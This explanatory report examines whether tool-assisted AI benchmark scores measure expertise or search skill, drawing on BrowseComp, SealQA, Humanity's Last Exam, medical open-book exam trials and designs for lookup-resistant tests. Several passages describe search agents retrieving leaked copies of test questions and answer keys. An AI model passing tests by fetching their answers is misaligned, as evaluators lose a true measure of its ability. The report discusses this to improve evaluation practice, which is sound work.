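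The two studies together give a rough limit on the share of correct answers that could be confirmations of what a model already knew. GLM 5.1 solved 23.3% of the questions in four closed-book attempts and 74.1% in a single run with search. Even if it confirmed every answer it could give from memory, about two-thirds of its correct answers with search were to questions it had failed in all four closed-book attempts. The calculation gives similar results for Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It is approximate because the set-ups differed and the closed-book scores may not cover exactly the same questions. It also counts an answer as new to the model even if the model would have guessed it with more attempts.

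Longer searches didn't produce better scores. GLM 5.1 was the most accurate of the six agents and made the fewest searches, typically 14 per question, while gpt-oss-120b was the least accurate and typically made 33. Runs that ended in a wrong answer were about two to three times as long as successful ones. Five of the six agents made most of their errors in runs where they never retrieved a page with the answer. Liu and Zhu saw much the same pattern when they ran four of the agents on 200 BrowseComp questions using the open web.

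### When search results conflict

BrowseComp mainly tests whether an agent can find the right pages. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote the questions in *SealQA* so that an ordinary search returns conflicting answers or no correct ones. They reworked the 111 questions in the hardest part, Seal-0, until GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and several other models had failed each one in 10 to 15 attempts. Seal-Hard has 254 questions, including these 111 and others nearly as difficult.

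They released the test in June 2025 and added GPT-5 later:

| Model | Seal-0, no search | Seal-0, search | Seal-Hard, no search | Seal-Hard, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 15.3% | 43.2% | 37.8% | 63.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.4% | 1.8% | 22.4% | 11.0% |

All three models date from 2025, and newer agents may do much better. GPT-5's scores could also be too high, because Pham and colleagues couldn't stop it from finding their published questions and answers online.

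Search halved DeepSeek-R1's score on Seal-Hard. The losses were largest where the model could already answer some questions without it. On questions about the years before 2024, its score fell from 35.6% to 14.8%, while on questions about 2025 it rose from zero to 5.4%. However, Pham and colleagues put Google results into the prompt rather than letting DeepSeek-R1 choose its own searches.

Some Seal-Hard questions resemble the experiment with the evidence removed, because the expected search results contain no correct answer. With search, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on these questions fell from 20.9% to 9.1%, while GPT-4.1's rose from 14.5% to 18.2% using ChatGPT's built-in search. So unhelpful results don't always make a model less accurate, and a model that can run its own searches may overcome them.

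People find these questions hard too. Five graduate-level researchers tried 50 of them, with unlimited Google searches and 15 minutes per question. They averaged 38.8%, and the best scored 64.0%, compared with 28.0% for o3. When Pham and colleagues gave the researchers one correct page and four misleading ones for each question, their average rose to only 50.4%.

GPT-4.1 also had trouble when it was given only the right page. It scored 48.0% on Seal-Hard under those conditions, compared with 93.5% on BrowseComp questions when Chen and colleagues gave it the supporting documents. Some of this gap comes from how Pham and colleagues chose the Seal-Hard questions, many of which they kept because GPT-4.1 had failed them. But finding the right page can't have been its only difficulty, since it still gave a wrong answer or none about half the time when it had that page.

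## Does a tool-assisted score measure expertise or skill at finding things?

A tool-assisted score measures both expertise and skill at finding things, but the score alone doesn't show how much of each. Open-book exams for doctors offer a partial guide. They still seem to test medical knowledge, and in one randomised trial the open-book version separated strong doctors from weak ones slightly better than the closed-book version did. But doctors who know more medicine are probably also better at looking it up, whereas AI models can be good at one and poor at the other.

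### What people take the score to mean

Developers usually present tool-assisted scores as evidence of expertise. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) says that its agent, which scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, took a "human-like approach" by looking for specialised information when it needed it. In November 2025 Moonshot announced on its Kimi site that its model K2 Thinking had scored 44.9% with search, browsing and code, and called this a record in "expert-level reasoning".

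The case for this reading is that real experts use references and software too. A pharmacist checks drug interactions in a database and an engineer runs simulations, and nobody thinks less of their expertise for it. On this view, the closed-book exam is the artificial one. Zoom lists "tool exclusion" among the shortcomings of other rankings, which it says leave people confused about the best results. (Zoom also has a system of its own in its ranking, at 53.0%.)

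Words like "reasoning" can be used to describe everything that raised the score. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it presented a score of 50.7% on the exam as a sign of "complex reasoning" through training and tool use. Han and colleagues give 25.4% for Grok 4 without tools. In Zoom's ranking, Grok 4 with tools has 38.6%, and Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several agents at once, has 44.4%. Heavy scored the 50.7% on only the questions without images. So of the 25 points between the lowest and highest figures, roughly 13 came with the tools, 6 with the extra agents and 6 with the easier set of questions.

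Moonshot blocked Hugging Face during the test because of possible leaks. It reports in its footnotes that K2 Thinking scored 51.3% without the block, 6.4 points higher than with it. Some of those points may have come from legitimate material on the site, but any that came from copies of the exam don't measure expertise. If most of them did, the effect was about ten times what Han and colleagues estimated for Perplexity's agents.

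Phan and colleagues, who organised the exam, claim less than these developers do. They write that high accuracy would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended questions and cutting-edge scientific knowledge, but would not alone suggest that a model can do research by itself. The models in their table of scores had no search. For a model with tools, the claim about performance still holds, but the claim about knowledge is weaker, because the model may have read the relevant science just before answering.

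People who build search agents care more about retrieval and tend to treat stored knowledge as a nuisance. *REDSearcher* (2026), which presents one such agent, compares several systems with and without tools and treats the gain from tools as a better sign of search ability than the final score. This measure favors its own agent, which had the lowest score without tools.

The gain in score from using tools is a flawed measure of search skill because it favours models that know little. Suppose one model knows 40% of the answers and another knows 10%, and each finds half of the answers it doesn't know. The first model rises to 70%, a gain of 30 points, and the second rises to 55%, a gain of 45. The second therefore looks like a much better searcher, though both search equally well.

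Han and colleagues advise evaluators of search agents to prefer tests written for information seeking, such as BrowseComp and Mind2Web 2, over general tests of knowledge and reasoning. Models can answer many questions on the general tests from memory, and people mainly use search agents to find current information or prepare in-depth reports. The advice is sensible, but it dates from August 2025, before *LiveBrowseComp* reported how much of BrowseComp some models could solve without searching.

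*LiveBrowseComp* treats a final score as a mixture of two abilities, knowing plausible answers beforehand and discovering answers through search. On this reading, interpreting a tool-assisted score requires a closed-book score as well. The evidence supports this reading better than the simpler ones, that the score measures only expertise or only search skill. MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro finished about three points apart on BrowseComp with tools, yet MiniMax solved more than twice as many questions without them.

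Even with both scores, the two abilities are hard to separate fully, because a model also uses what it knows to write its queries. *From Intent to Evidence* (2026) tries to separate them within a single run by calculating two scores, one that weights tasks by how hard the information is to find and one that weights them by how much reasoning it takes to use. Among the deep research agents it tested, Perplexity's had the highest search score (12.9%) and Grok's had the highest reasoning score (21.6%), so the systems may well have different strengths. But if both of these scores depend on solving the whole task, as they seem to, an agent that finds every document but makes a mistake in the last step loses credit for its searching too.

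### The argument from GPQA's non-experts

GPQA's human trial seems to support the expertise reading, since the non-experts had web access and still did far worse than the experts. Doing well must therefore take something more than web access. The blog From the New World argues that it takes highly specific expertise, not general reasoning, because GPQA's makers set out to write questions that clever generalists can't solve.

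A low score for people with browsers doesn't by itself show that a test requires expertise. Moonshot cites a human baseline of 29.2% on BrowseComp, whose questions require patience much more than training. GPQA provides stronger evidence because it compares non-experts with experts on the same questions.

The argument still doesn't carry over directly to models, because a model isn't an outsider to any of these subjects. In the earlier example of the clinic with the odd potassium readings, a model trained on laboratory handbooks may fail to name the cause unaided, but it could easily search for contamination from collection tubes and recognise the right page. GPQA's trial shows that web access does little for people with no background in the subject. It didn't test people with some background in every subject, because no such people exist, but every large model has something like that background.

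Models can also search for longer. Moonshot allowed K2 Thinking up to 120 steps per question on Humanity's Last Exam. A GPQA non-expert would have had to finish a step every 15 seconds to take that many in half an hour.

But the number of searches probably isn't a model's main advantage. Liu and Zhu compared agents on questions that some answered correctly and others didn't. The successful agents made 14 fewer searches on average, and the share of the supporting documents they found was 54 percentage points higher. They searched less partly because an agent that has found the answer can stop looking. The results also suggest that the choice of queries matters a great deal, and choosing good queries is easier for a model that already knows something about the subject.

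A better comparison for such a model would be people who know something about the subject before they look anything up. Medical education researchers have studied such people for years.

### When doctors may look things up

*Effect of access to an electronic medical resource on performance characteristics* (Lipner, Brossman and colleagues, 2017) reports the best evidence, a randomised trial of 825 physicians run by the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), which certifies specialists. All the physicians took the same exam, either closed-book or with UpToDate, an online medical reference, and with either the usual time or 15 extra minutes.

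Physicians with the reference spent an average of 110 seconds per question, 39% longer than the 79 seconds spent by those without it. Average discrimination, a measure of how well a question separates stronger from weaker candidates, was 0.39 with the reference and 0.34 without it, so the exam did not get worse at telling physicians apart. Kuehn (2017), who covered the trial for the medical news site Medscape, reports that the more skilled physicians benefited more from the reference.

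Lipner and colleagues also checked whether the pattern of answers reflected one underlying ability or several. If searching were a separate skill that mattered a lot, some good doctors would lose marks on questions that required it, and a second factor would appear in the data. They found one strong factor and concluded that the exam measured the same thing with or without the reference.

The trial supports the expertise reading, but only for people like its participants. Doctors learn to use references while they learn medicine, and a statistical analysis can't separate two abilities that rise and fall together. In models, the two abilities don't always go together, as MiniMax and DeepSeek show. Each physician also took only one version of the exam, so the trial can't show whether individuals would have ranked differently on another version.

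The trial had other limits. The participants had no career at stake, and they had one carefully edited reference instead of the open web. ABIM employed several of the researchers and planned to introduce open-book exams, and UpToDate was a potential supplier.

Access to references can raise exam scores considerably. *Effects and Unforeseen Consequences of Accessing References* (2018) analysed results from 546 physicians who took a medical subspecialty exam to keep their certification. Those with references averaged 534 points and those without averaged 473, after adjusting for each physician's performance on their first certification exam. Access accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores. Physicians with references were also over 13 times more likely to finish a section with less than a minute left.

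In *Assessment of factual recall and higher-order cognitive domains*, Davies, McLean and colleagues (2021) compared the closed-book exam that second-year medical students at Imperial College London took in 2019 with the one that the next year's students took at home during the pandemic, with full access to the internet. The average score rose from 72.1% to 85.7%. The gain was 15.7 points on recall questions and 14.0 points on questions that tested understanding or application. Davies and colleagues stress the larger gain in recall, but the difference was less than two points, so looking things up also helped with much more than bare facts.

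The students' scores were also closer together, with the middle half spanning 14.9 points in 2019 and 6.2 in 2020, probably partly because many were close to full marks. Students' results were slightly more consistent across questions than before (a standard measure of this rose from 0.91 to 0.94). That consistency may not reflect medical knowledge, since a student who searches well or phones a friend will do better across the whole paper. The two exams had only 16 questions in common, and nobody supervised the second, so some of the rise may be unrelated to internet access. An earlier study of the same school's final-year students, whose course concentrates on clinical reasoning, found the same median mark in both formats.

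Older research doesn't show a consistent gain from open-book exams. *Comparing open-book and closed-book examinations* (Durning, Dong and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 37 studies published up to June 2013, and the results tended to favour closed-book exams, particularly when students had prepared more for them. *Effects of Transition from Closed-Book to Open-Book Assessment on Students' Scores*, a paper on a pharmacy course, cites a systematic review in which most of the data showed no significant difference. Findings on time are more consistent, and *Evolving Assessment in Medical Education* puts the extra time for open-book exams at 10% to 60%.

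Preparation may explain much of the disagreement about how open-book exams affect scores. In a survey of the physicians in Lipner and colleagues' trial, 43% said they would spend less time preparing for an open-book exam. A model has the same training whether or not it can use tools, so its score isn't affected in this way. The average effect of open-book exams on people's scores is therefore a poor guide to how much a model will gain from tools.

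In the trial, more able physicians gained more from the reference, but weaker AI models have often gained more from tools than stronger ones, as they did on the chart-reading tests and, among Anthropic's models, on Humanity's Last Exam. Time may partly explain this difference. The physicians spent under two minutes on each question, so the reference was most useful to those who already knew what to look for. An agent with 120 steps can recover from a poor first query by trying many others. Evaluators could test this explanation by cutting the number of steps. If the weaker models' scores fall more, those models had been making up for gaps in their knowledge by searching longer.

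ABIM has since accepted looking things up as part of a doctor's competence. Since 2022, endocrinologists have been able to keep their certification by answering 30 open-book questions online every quarter, according to *Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment as a driver for learning*. There is also some evidence that references help patients. *Impact of Clinicians' Use of Electronic Knowledge Resources* pooled seven studies and found a small improvement in outcomes such as complications and length of stay (0.19 standard deviations), although results varied widely between studies.

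But ABIM uses the open-book format for doctors who have already passed an earlier certification exam, so it doesn't depend on the open-book score alone. A developer who publishes only a tool-assisted score offers no equivalent of that earlier exam.

A high score on an open-book exam also doesn't show that someone can do the job well. In an editorial that Kuehn describes, Steven Weinberger of the American College of Physicians argued that an exam's relevance to patients matters more than how well its questions separate candidates. The same objection applies to models. Search lowered scores in half of the comparisons on PRBench's finance and legal questions. If tool-assisted exam scores reflected expertise as professionals practise it, the tools should help with this kind of professional work too.

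### Telling knowledge and searching apart

Four changes to a test would help to show what a tool-assisted score depends on:

| Change | Result that points to knowledge | Result that points to retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Take the tools away | The score falls a little | The score falls a lot |
| Change the search engine but not the model | The score hardly moves | The score moves a lot |
| Give the model the right source | It still gets many questions wrong | It gets nearly all of them right |
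| Plant a wrong source in the search results | It rejects the source | It repeats the error |

A paired run tests a model on the same questions with and without its tools. Medical schools do something similar with students. In the "triple jump" exam that Cutrer (2015) describes, students examine an actor playing a patient, answer questions about treatment unaided, then look things up and answer again. Examiners can also grade the searching.

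An evaluator could give a model the same three steps and see which answers changed, and whether for better or worse. But a model that has just committed to an answer may search mainly for evidence that supports it. The evaluator could check for this with a separate run in which the model can search from the start.

On BrowseComp-Plus, a better search engine more than doubled GPT-4.1's score, so a large part of the higher score came from the search engine rather than the model.

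*Think Big, Search Small* (2026) varies the agents that search, while one fixed model writes every final answer from what they find. For the fixed model, it chose Qwen3-32B, which got 18.6% of the 3,869 questions right with no retrieval, over a DeepSeek model that got 36.7%. An answering model that already knows the answer will succeed even when the searcher finds nothing useful, which hides the difference between good and bad searchers. Qwen's 18.6% means this still happens sometimes. Using the same answering model throughout also doesn't remove the knowledge that each searching agent uses to write its queries.

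When given the right documents, GPT-4.1 answered nearly all of the BrowseComp questions but only about half of those in SealQA's harder set.

The same experiment would be informative on Humanity's Last Exam. Evaluators could give the model the papers that the contributors' solutions rely on. The model might then be able to answer the question about the hummingbird's tendons by reading one sentence, but the one about syllables in the Psalms would still take some work. A high score on questions like the Psalms one would be better evidence of expertise, even if the model had a browser.

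An expert can often tell when a reference is mistaken. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tests models for this by putting false values into their search results. A language model then grades each response on whether it commits to the true value or the planted one, and on whether it warns the user that the results may be unreliable. Attributing a value to the search results doesn't count as a warning.

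*The Synthetic Web* (2026) builds miniature internets of thousands of linked articles, each labelled for accuracy, credibility and bias. Agents rarely searched more when the articles disagreed. They were also poor at combining what they found, and stayed highly confident when they were wrong. OpenAI acknowledged a similar weakness when it launched deep research, saying the tool could struggle to tell authoritative information from rumours.

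The articles in these miniature internets are designed so that a model can't answer from memory. That makes them a good test of how agents weigh sources in general, but a poor test of expertise, because subject knowledge can't help anyone spot the false ones. To test expertise, an evaluator would have to plant errors in a field the model is supposed to know. For example, a page might give the normal level of potassium in the blood as 14 millimoles per litre, about three times the true figure. Any doctor would reject that number without a second source, and so should a model that knows medicine.

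## Can questions still be written that a searching agent cannot look up?

Such questions can still be written, but a model may still solve them easily. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 physics problems whose answers, as far as the problem writers knew, were not public. Questions about very recent, obscure facts have been harder for models. On one set of these, the best of 11 models averaged 43%.

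Test makers have five main ways to protect questions, but none blocks every way a model could get the answer. For example, a model can't answer a question about yesterday's share prices from memory, but it can look them up with a browser.

### Facts too recent for training

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) points out that a question is certain to require a search only if its answer is missing from the model's training data and present in the search results. Different models' training data end at different dates, so the benchmark relies on obscure subjects and questions with several steps rather than trying to meet this condition.

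*LiveBrowseComp* comes closer by using facts that are both new and obscure. Its 335 questions went through five stages:

1. **Collect recent events.** The researchers took records from the previous 90 days from six databases, which cover news, films, video games, software flaws, sports and earthquakes. They chose 90 days because new web pages usually take less time than that to reach a model's training data.
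2. **Remove famous events.** A film scored well if few people had rated it and it had earned nothing at the box office. For news, a language model rated how widely known each story was, and the researchers kept a middle band between junk pages and world headlines. This cut about 459,000 articles to 1,000.
3. **Remove unstable answers.** Box-office totals and league standings went, because they could change within the 90 days.
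4. **Write the question.** An annotator combined several clues, at least one of which depended on a recent fact. The answer could not appear in the first three pages of search results for the question's own wording.
5. **Check it.** Three people checked the evidence and looked for other answers that fitted, using candidates from four AI models with search. Three people tried to replace every recent page with an older one, and the question failed if they could. Three more tried to solve it, and it failed if any of them succeeded within 30 minutes.

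The answer to one question is the title of an eight-minute documentary released in March 2026. The clues describe the film's theme and its two production companies, one of which is named after a budgeting method in which every cycle starts from zero. A model trained before the release can't have learned about the film, but a searcher can use the budgeting method to identify the company and then find the film.

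The answer can be older if a clue is recent. Another question asks what year a flaw in an email marketing tool occurred. The answer is 2020, but one clue is the severity score of a different flaw disclosed in 2026.

Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With web search, a page reader and, for some models, extra tools such as a code sandbox, they scored as follows, averaged over four attempts:

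| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp |
|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% (1st) | 41.5% (2nd) |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% (2nd) | 43.2% (1st) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% (3rd) | 41.4% (3rd) |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% (4th) | 33.9% (7th) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% (5th) | 40.0% (4th) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.4% (6th) | 31.7% (8th) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4% (7th) | 38.3% (5th) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.6% (8th) | 30.5% (9th) |
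| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% (9th) | 28.0% (11th) |
| GLM 5.0 | 59.0% (10th) | 28.5% (10th) |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% (11th) | 37.6% (6th) |

These questions are hard to answer from memory, but every answer is on a public page, so a better search agent will find more of them. The models in the table date from spring 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may already score much higher.

A separate group of people tried questions from both sets and had to work for at least two hours before giving up on one. They solved 31% of the LiveBrowseComp questions and 30% of the BrowseComp ones. The researchers conclude that the two sets are about equally hard to search, and that the models did worse on the new one because memory no longer helped them. That is probably a large part of the explanation, and it is consistent with the results for MiniMax, which had solved the most BrowseComp questions from memory and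 came last on LiveBrowseComp. But questions that are equally hard for people can differ in difficulty for agents. The agents' only search service may cover new, obscure pages poorly, and leaked answers may have raised their BrowseComp scores.

The change in rankings is weaker evidence. The rank correlation between the two tests (1 would mean an identical order) was 0.74, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart. With only 11 models, a single model can change the correlation substantially. DeepSeek v3.2 rose from last place to sixth. Calculated from the table, the correlation is about 0.77 with that model and 0.92 without it. The top four models on LiveBrowseComp are also within about three points, too close to rank reliably on 335 questions.

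The set also has to be renewed, because later models will train on pages from early 2026 and the questions are now online. Renewal is expensive. Three people had to try each surviving question for half an hour without solving it, which comes to about 500 hours for the whole set, or roughly $4,800 at the annotators' rate of $9.60 an hour. That excludes the writing, the other checks and the rejected drafts.

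Automation makes it easier to renew questions but introduces more mistakes. *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to write 400 English and 400 Chinese questions from web pages, with answers based on facts from 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 46.2% with tools and 9.0% without, while people solved 22% within two hours. Human reviewers examined 400 of the questions and found at least one fault in 12.2% of them. The 9.0% score without tools is well above the 2% on LiveBrowseComp, possibly because EvoBrowseComp's questions could also use older facts as clues.

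### Results nobody has published

For TheoPhysEval, Chandra and colleagues asked physicists for problems whose answers were easy to check, hard to guess and not available anywhere. Some contributors used unpublished results from their research notes. More often, contributors changed the parameters of a calculation in one of their recent papers, as in the earlier example from black hole physics. *PHYRD* uses a similar method for its 43 "Discover" problems, which change the theoretical conditions of published work.

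Five models tried the 50 TheoPhysEval problems once with web search and once without. They could write and run programs both times, so neither score is closed-book:

| Model | Solved with web search and code | Solved with code only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

A typical problem takes a world expert up to about a day. Astra's runs with search cost an average of $2.33 per problem. The answers were unavailable, but the methods were in the literature. Chandra and colleagues infer that the leading models have memorised much of that literature. The differences between the two columns are small enough to be due to chance.

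Search sometimes led models to the wrong method. On the black hole problem, Gemini and GLM used the published five-dimensional formulas without adapting them to four dimensions. On another problem, Opus took its starting data from a related paper, although the question specified different data. It didn't make that mistake without search.

Models have improved quickly on this kind of question. In February 2025, Chung, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested models on the 57 new problems in *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)*, and the research-level ones were mostly unsolved. Chandra and colleagues used different problems, so scores on the two sets aren't directly comparable, but they believe theirs are, on average, more advanced than those in earlier collections.

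One drawback of using unpublished results is that few people have checked them. Astra at first seemed to fail several more problems, but when the contributors looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the corrected answers agreed with Astra's. The one problem it still failed gives a curve and asks for the equation that produced it, and the intended solution relies partly on a loose reading of the question.

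Proofs are even harder to mark. For the first round of *First Proof* in February 2026, mathematicians posted ten unpublished problems, encrypted the answers and let anyone attempt the problems for a week. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, AI models collectively solved at least six, but some proofs were nearly impossible to check, and it was sometimes unclear how much people had helped. OpenAI first thought its proof for one problem was probably correct, but later concluded it was wrong.

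For the next round, described in *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four AI systems themselves and had 30 expert referees judge 39 proofs. Between them, the systems solved seven problems. One closely resembled a problem that its author had already solved in print, and three systems solved it by adapting the published proof. An unpublished answer can therefore be only a few steps from a published one.

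By the third round in October 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten problems, and ProofCouncil, an academic system built on public models, solved nine. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) notes that both had web search.

Test makers can go further and ask questions that nobody has answered. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, chose 68 open problems from a collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, so the test needs no answer key. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%) and four other models solved none. The models had no internet access but could consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers.

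Such questions resist lookup until someone publishes a solution. But when scores are near zero, it is hard to tell which model is better, and a model can find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean.

### Private question sets

If the questions stay secret, an agent can't find the test or its answer key by searching. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam keep some of their questions private. But secrecy doesn't hide the underlying facts, so an agent given a private question about a hummingbird's tendons could still find the anatomy paper that answers it.

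The main drawback of keeping questions private is that outsiders can't check them. FutureHouse could compare the exam's chemistry and biology answers with the literature only because those answers were public.

Questions are also hard to keep secret, since evaluators have to send them to the company that runs the model. For their preliminary tests, Abouzaid and colleagues used only services that agreed not to retain any data, which ruled out ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. An agent that searches the web may also send parts of a question to a search company.

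The problems stayed private only until the test was over. The four systems ran between May 28 and June 1, 2026, and the problems, human solutions, AI proofs and referee reports came out on June 10. Anyone can now check the results, but the next round needed ten new problems.

### The same question with new values

Test makers can use questions whose answers change over time instead of hiding the answers. *LiveSearch* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses financial questions with fixed wording, each with a small program that gets the current answer from a professional database every day. One question asks for the closing price of Beijing Automotive's shares on the latest trading day.

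Over three days in September 2026, 76 of 109 answers changed at least once. Someone who submitted the previous day's answer key would have got 66 questions wrong on the first attempt and 68 on the second. The method works much better for share prices than for interest rates, which barely moved.

This makes a leaked answer key nearly useless, but it doesn't stop search. Six models with ordinary web search scored between 70.9% and 76.7%. They usually searched enough, and their mistakes tended to come from definitions. For instance, the "latest trading session" for a rarely traded share means the last day anyone traded it, but agents reported a later day with no trades.

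The database is proprietary, so outsiders can't freely rerun the programs. The method also needs a reliable source of changing data, which most academic subjects don't have.

Changing a question's subject as well as its values produces many more questions. *DRBENCHER* (Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian, 2026) generates questions from templates and a public database of facts. In one example, an agent has to recognise the Zugspitze, a German mountain, from indirect clues, find its height (2,962 metres) and use it in a calculation about a pendulum. A program works out the correct answer, and choosing a different mountain gives a new question.

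Human reviewers judged only 76% of these questions and answers valid, and outdated database entries caused 35% of the errors. An agent can therefore lose a mark by finding a newer figure than the one in the database. The best model identified the right subject 86% of the time but gave the right final answer only 20% of the time. Its main difficulty was finding the right figures.

Changing the values in a question doesn't make it hard if the agent already knows the procedure for answering it. *Era by Eon* (2026) tests agents on a company's business data and can change the entities and answers in its questions. The four strongest of six models still got 22 to 25 of its 27 computable questions right when they could run code. Its makers then added questions for which the obvious source can mislead. In one, the customer database lists timing as the reason for an outcome that had another cause.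 Agents gave one correct answer in 84 runs on two of the hardest new questions.

### Testing drafts on current agents

BrowseComp and Humanity's Last Exam could check their questions only against early search agents. Some newer test makers run an agent on every draft question as they write it.

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *K-BROWSECOMP*, did this for 100 questions based on Korean web pages. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the drafts, and each had to pass three filters:

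- An agent ran several searches, and the draft failed if the answer appeared in the results.
- A model received the source page and had to find the answer there, which showed that the question was answerable.
- GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3 Flash tried the question with web search but without direct access to the page, and both had to fail.

The agent revised failed drafts for up to four rounds. Of 268 candidates, 100 passed. Of the 168 rejected, most had answers that appeared in the search results, and 66 could be solved by one or both of the smaller models.

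The filter for Humanity's Last Exam let through wrong answer keys. The filter that supplies the source page should also catch many such errors, but it can't detect an error in the page itself.

GPT-5.5 scored 26% on the 100 filtered questions and 45.67% on 300 that people had written. The filtering probably made the questions harder, though the two sets also cover different subjects. But GPT-5.5, a stronger model than the two used as filters, could already answer a quarter of the filtered questions with only ten searches each. Models used as filters can't be scored fairly on the resulting test, because the test makers chose questions those models had failed.

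The filter's strictness also matters. *EvoBrowseComp* discarded a question as too easy only if all six of its test models could answer it, so a question that five could answer stayed in.

Agents are particularly useful for finding literature that a question's author doesn't know. Abouzaid and colleagues dropped two candidate problems after preliminary tests. A model's response immediately reduced one to a known result, and an AI search found a paper from which the answer to the other followed quickly.

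### Choosing a design

Evaluators who want to measure search skill should use recent, obscure facts and also run the test without tools. The score without tools shows whether the models have memorized the facts, and a rise in that score suggests that the questions need replacing.

Unpublished results are a better choice for testing specialist reasoning. The score will still depend partly on a model's recall of the literature, but an agent can't copy a finished answer. Open problems can test whether a model can produce something new, as long as a computer or a panel of experts can assess the result.

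Private questions are most useful alongside a public set written to the same rules. If a model does much better on the public questions, it may have seen their answers in training or found them online. For this comparison to work, the two sets must be equally difficult, which the evaluator can check with models that predate both.

Questions with a new answer each day can be reused for years, but their difficulty can still change as websites and search tools change. A fixed library is better for comparing search methods under identical conditions. In *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) built one from 25.6 million Wikipedia pages and paired it with 232 questions derived from BrowseComp. Their library is far larger than the BrowseComp-Plus library, so an agent has many more misleading pages to rule out. But the questions are old, and models may already know some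 of the answers.

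## What should evaluators report about the tools a model was given?

Evaluators should report everything that determined how much help a model had: its tools, any blocked sites, its budget and its number of attempts. They should also report which questions they used, how they marked the answers, and how the same model scored without tools. Otherwise, even two scores for the same model can be impossible to compare.

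### One model, four scores

Grok 4 has four scores on Humanity's Last Exam, all from its launch in July 2025:

| Score | Version | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 25.4% | Grok 4 | No tools |
| 38.6% | Grok 4 | Tools |
| 44.4% | Grok 4 Heavy | Tools, several agents at once |
| 50.7% | Grok 4 Heavy | Tools, several agents at once, questions without images only |

Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* reports the first three. The fourth comes from xAI's launch announcement, *Grok 4* (2025), with the label "text-only subset".

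The last two scores may differ in more than the subset of questions used. Zoom, whose ranking covers agents with tools, counts 2,158 text-only questions. Heavy's 50.7% is about 1,094 right answers on those, and its 44.4% is 1,110 on the full 2,500. If both scores came from the same run, Heavy answered about 16 of the 342 questions with images correctly, or 5%. The same calculation gives about 45% for Kimi K2.6, which scored 55.5% on the text-only questions and 54.0% on the full exam. Heavy may have been bad at reading images, or the 50.7% may come from a run with a larger computing budget, since xAI's chart for the text-only questions plots accuracy against computing power.

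Several writers have mixed up these scores or compared them loosely. DeepLearning.AI's *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* gives 44.4% as Heavy's score without tools, but Heavy had tools when it got that score. Wang and colleagues cite the rise from 25.4% to 44.4% to show what active searching adds, although the last 5.8 points came with the extra agents. Han and colleagues compare Heavy's 50.7% with web search to Grok 4's 25.4% without it, and don't mention that the 50.7% leaves out the questions with images. xAI calls Heavy the first model to score 50% on the exam, which is true only of the text-only questions.

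### What three evaluators disclosed

Anthropic gives much more detail about how it tested Claude Mythos Preview on the exam. The model could search the web, open pages and run code, with a limit of 3 million tokens. The scaffold condensed the work so far every 50,000 tokens to make room for more. A blocklist applied to the search tool and the page reader. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers and checked every transcript for answers taken from material about the exam. Anthropic marked the confirmed cases wrong.

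The researchers behind *LiveBrowseComp* also ran Humanity's Last Exam, with one scaffold for 11 models. The table compares the three disclosures on eleven items that evaluators should report:

| Item | Grok 4 Heavy | Claude Mythos Preview | *LiveBrowseComp*'s 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and search provider | Python and internet; provider not named | Search, page reader, code; provider not named | Search through Serper, page reader, code; extra tools for some models |
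| Dates of the run | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Whether code could reach the internet | Not given | Not given | Not given for the live web |
| Blocklist | None mentioned | Published in full | None mentioned |
| Limits | Not given | 3 million tokens | 256,000 tokens, 250 steps |
| Attempts and parallel agents | Several agents, number not given | Average of five attempts | Average of four attempts |
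| Question set | Text-only for the 50.7% | All 2,500 | Not given |
| Grader | Not given | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-OSS |
| Leak audit and regrading | None mentioned | Every transcript; confirmed leaks count as wrong | None mentioned |
| Closed-book score | Only for single-agent Grok 4 | Yes | For six of the models, with different settings |
| Human comparison | None | None | None for this exam |

### What the tools could reach

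The search provider can matter as much as the model. A better search engine more than doubled GPT-4.1's score on BrowseComp-Plus. *LiveBrowseComp* names its search provider and acknowledges that a model's apparent skill may partly reflect what that provider covers. It also describes its page reader, which summarises each page according to the goal the agent specifies, so the agent may never see a detail that the summary leaves out.

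The dates of an experiment matter because the web changes. Han and colleagues report that they ran theirs from May 15 to June 15, 2025, so someone who repeats it and finds fewer leaks can consider whether copies have been removed from the web since then. Without the dates, they might mistake the drop for an improvement in the agents.

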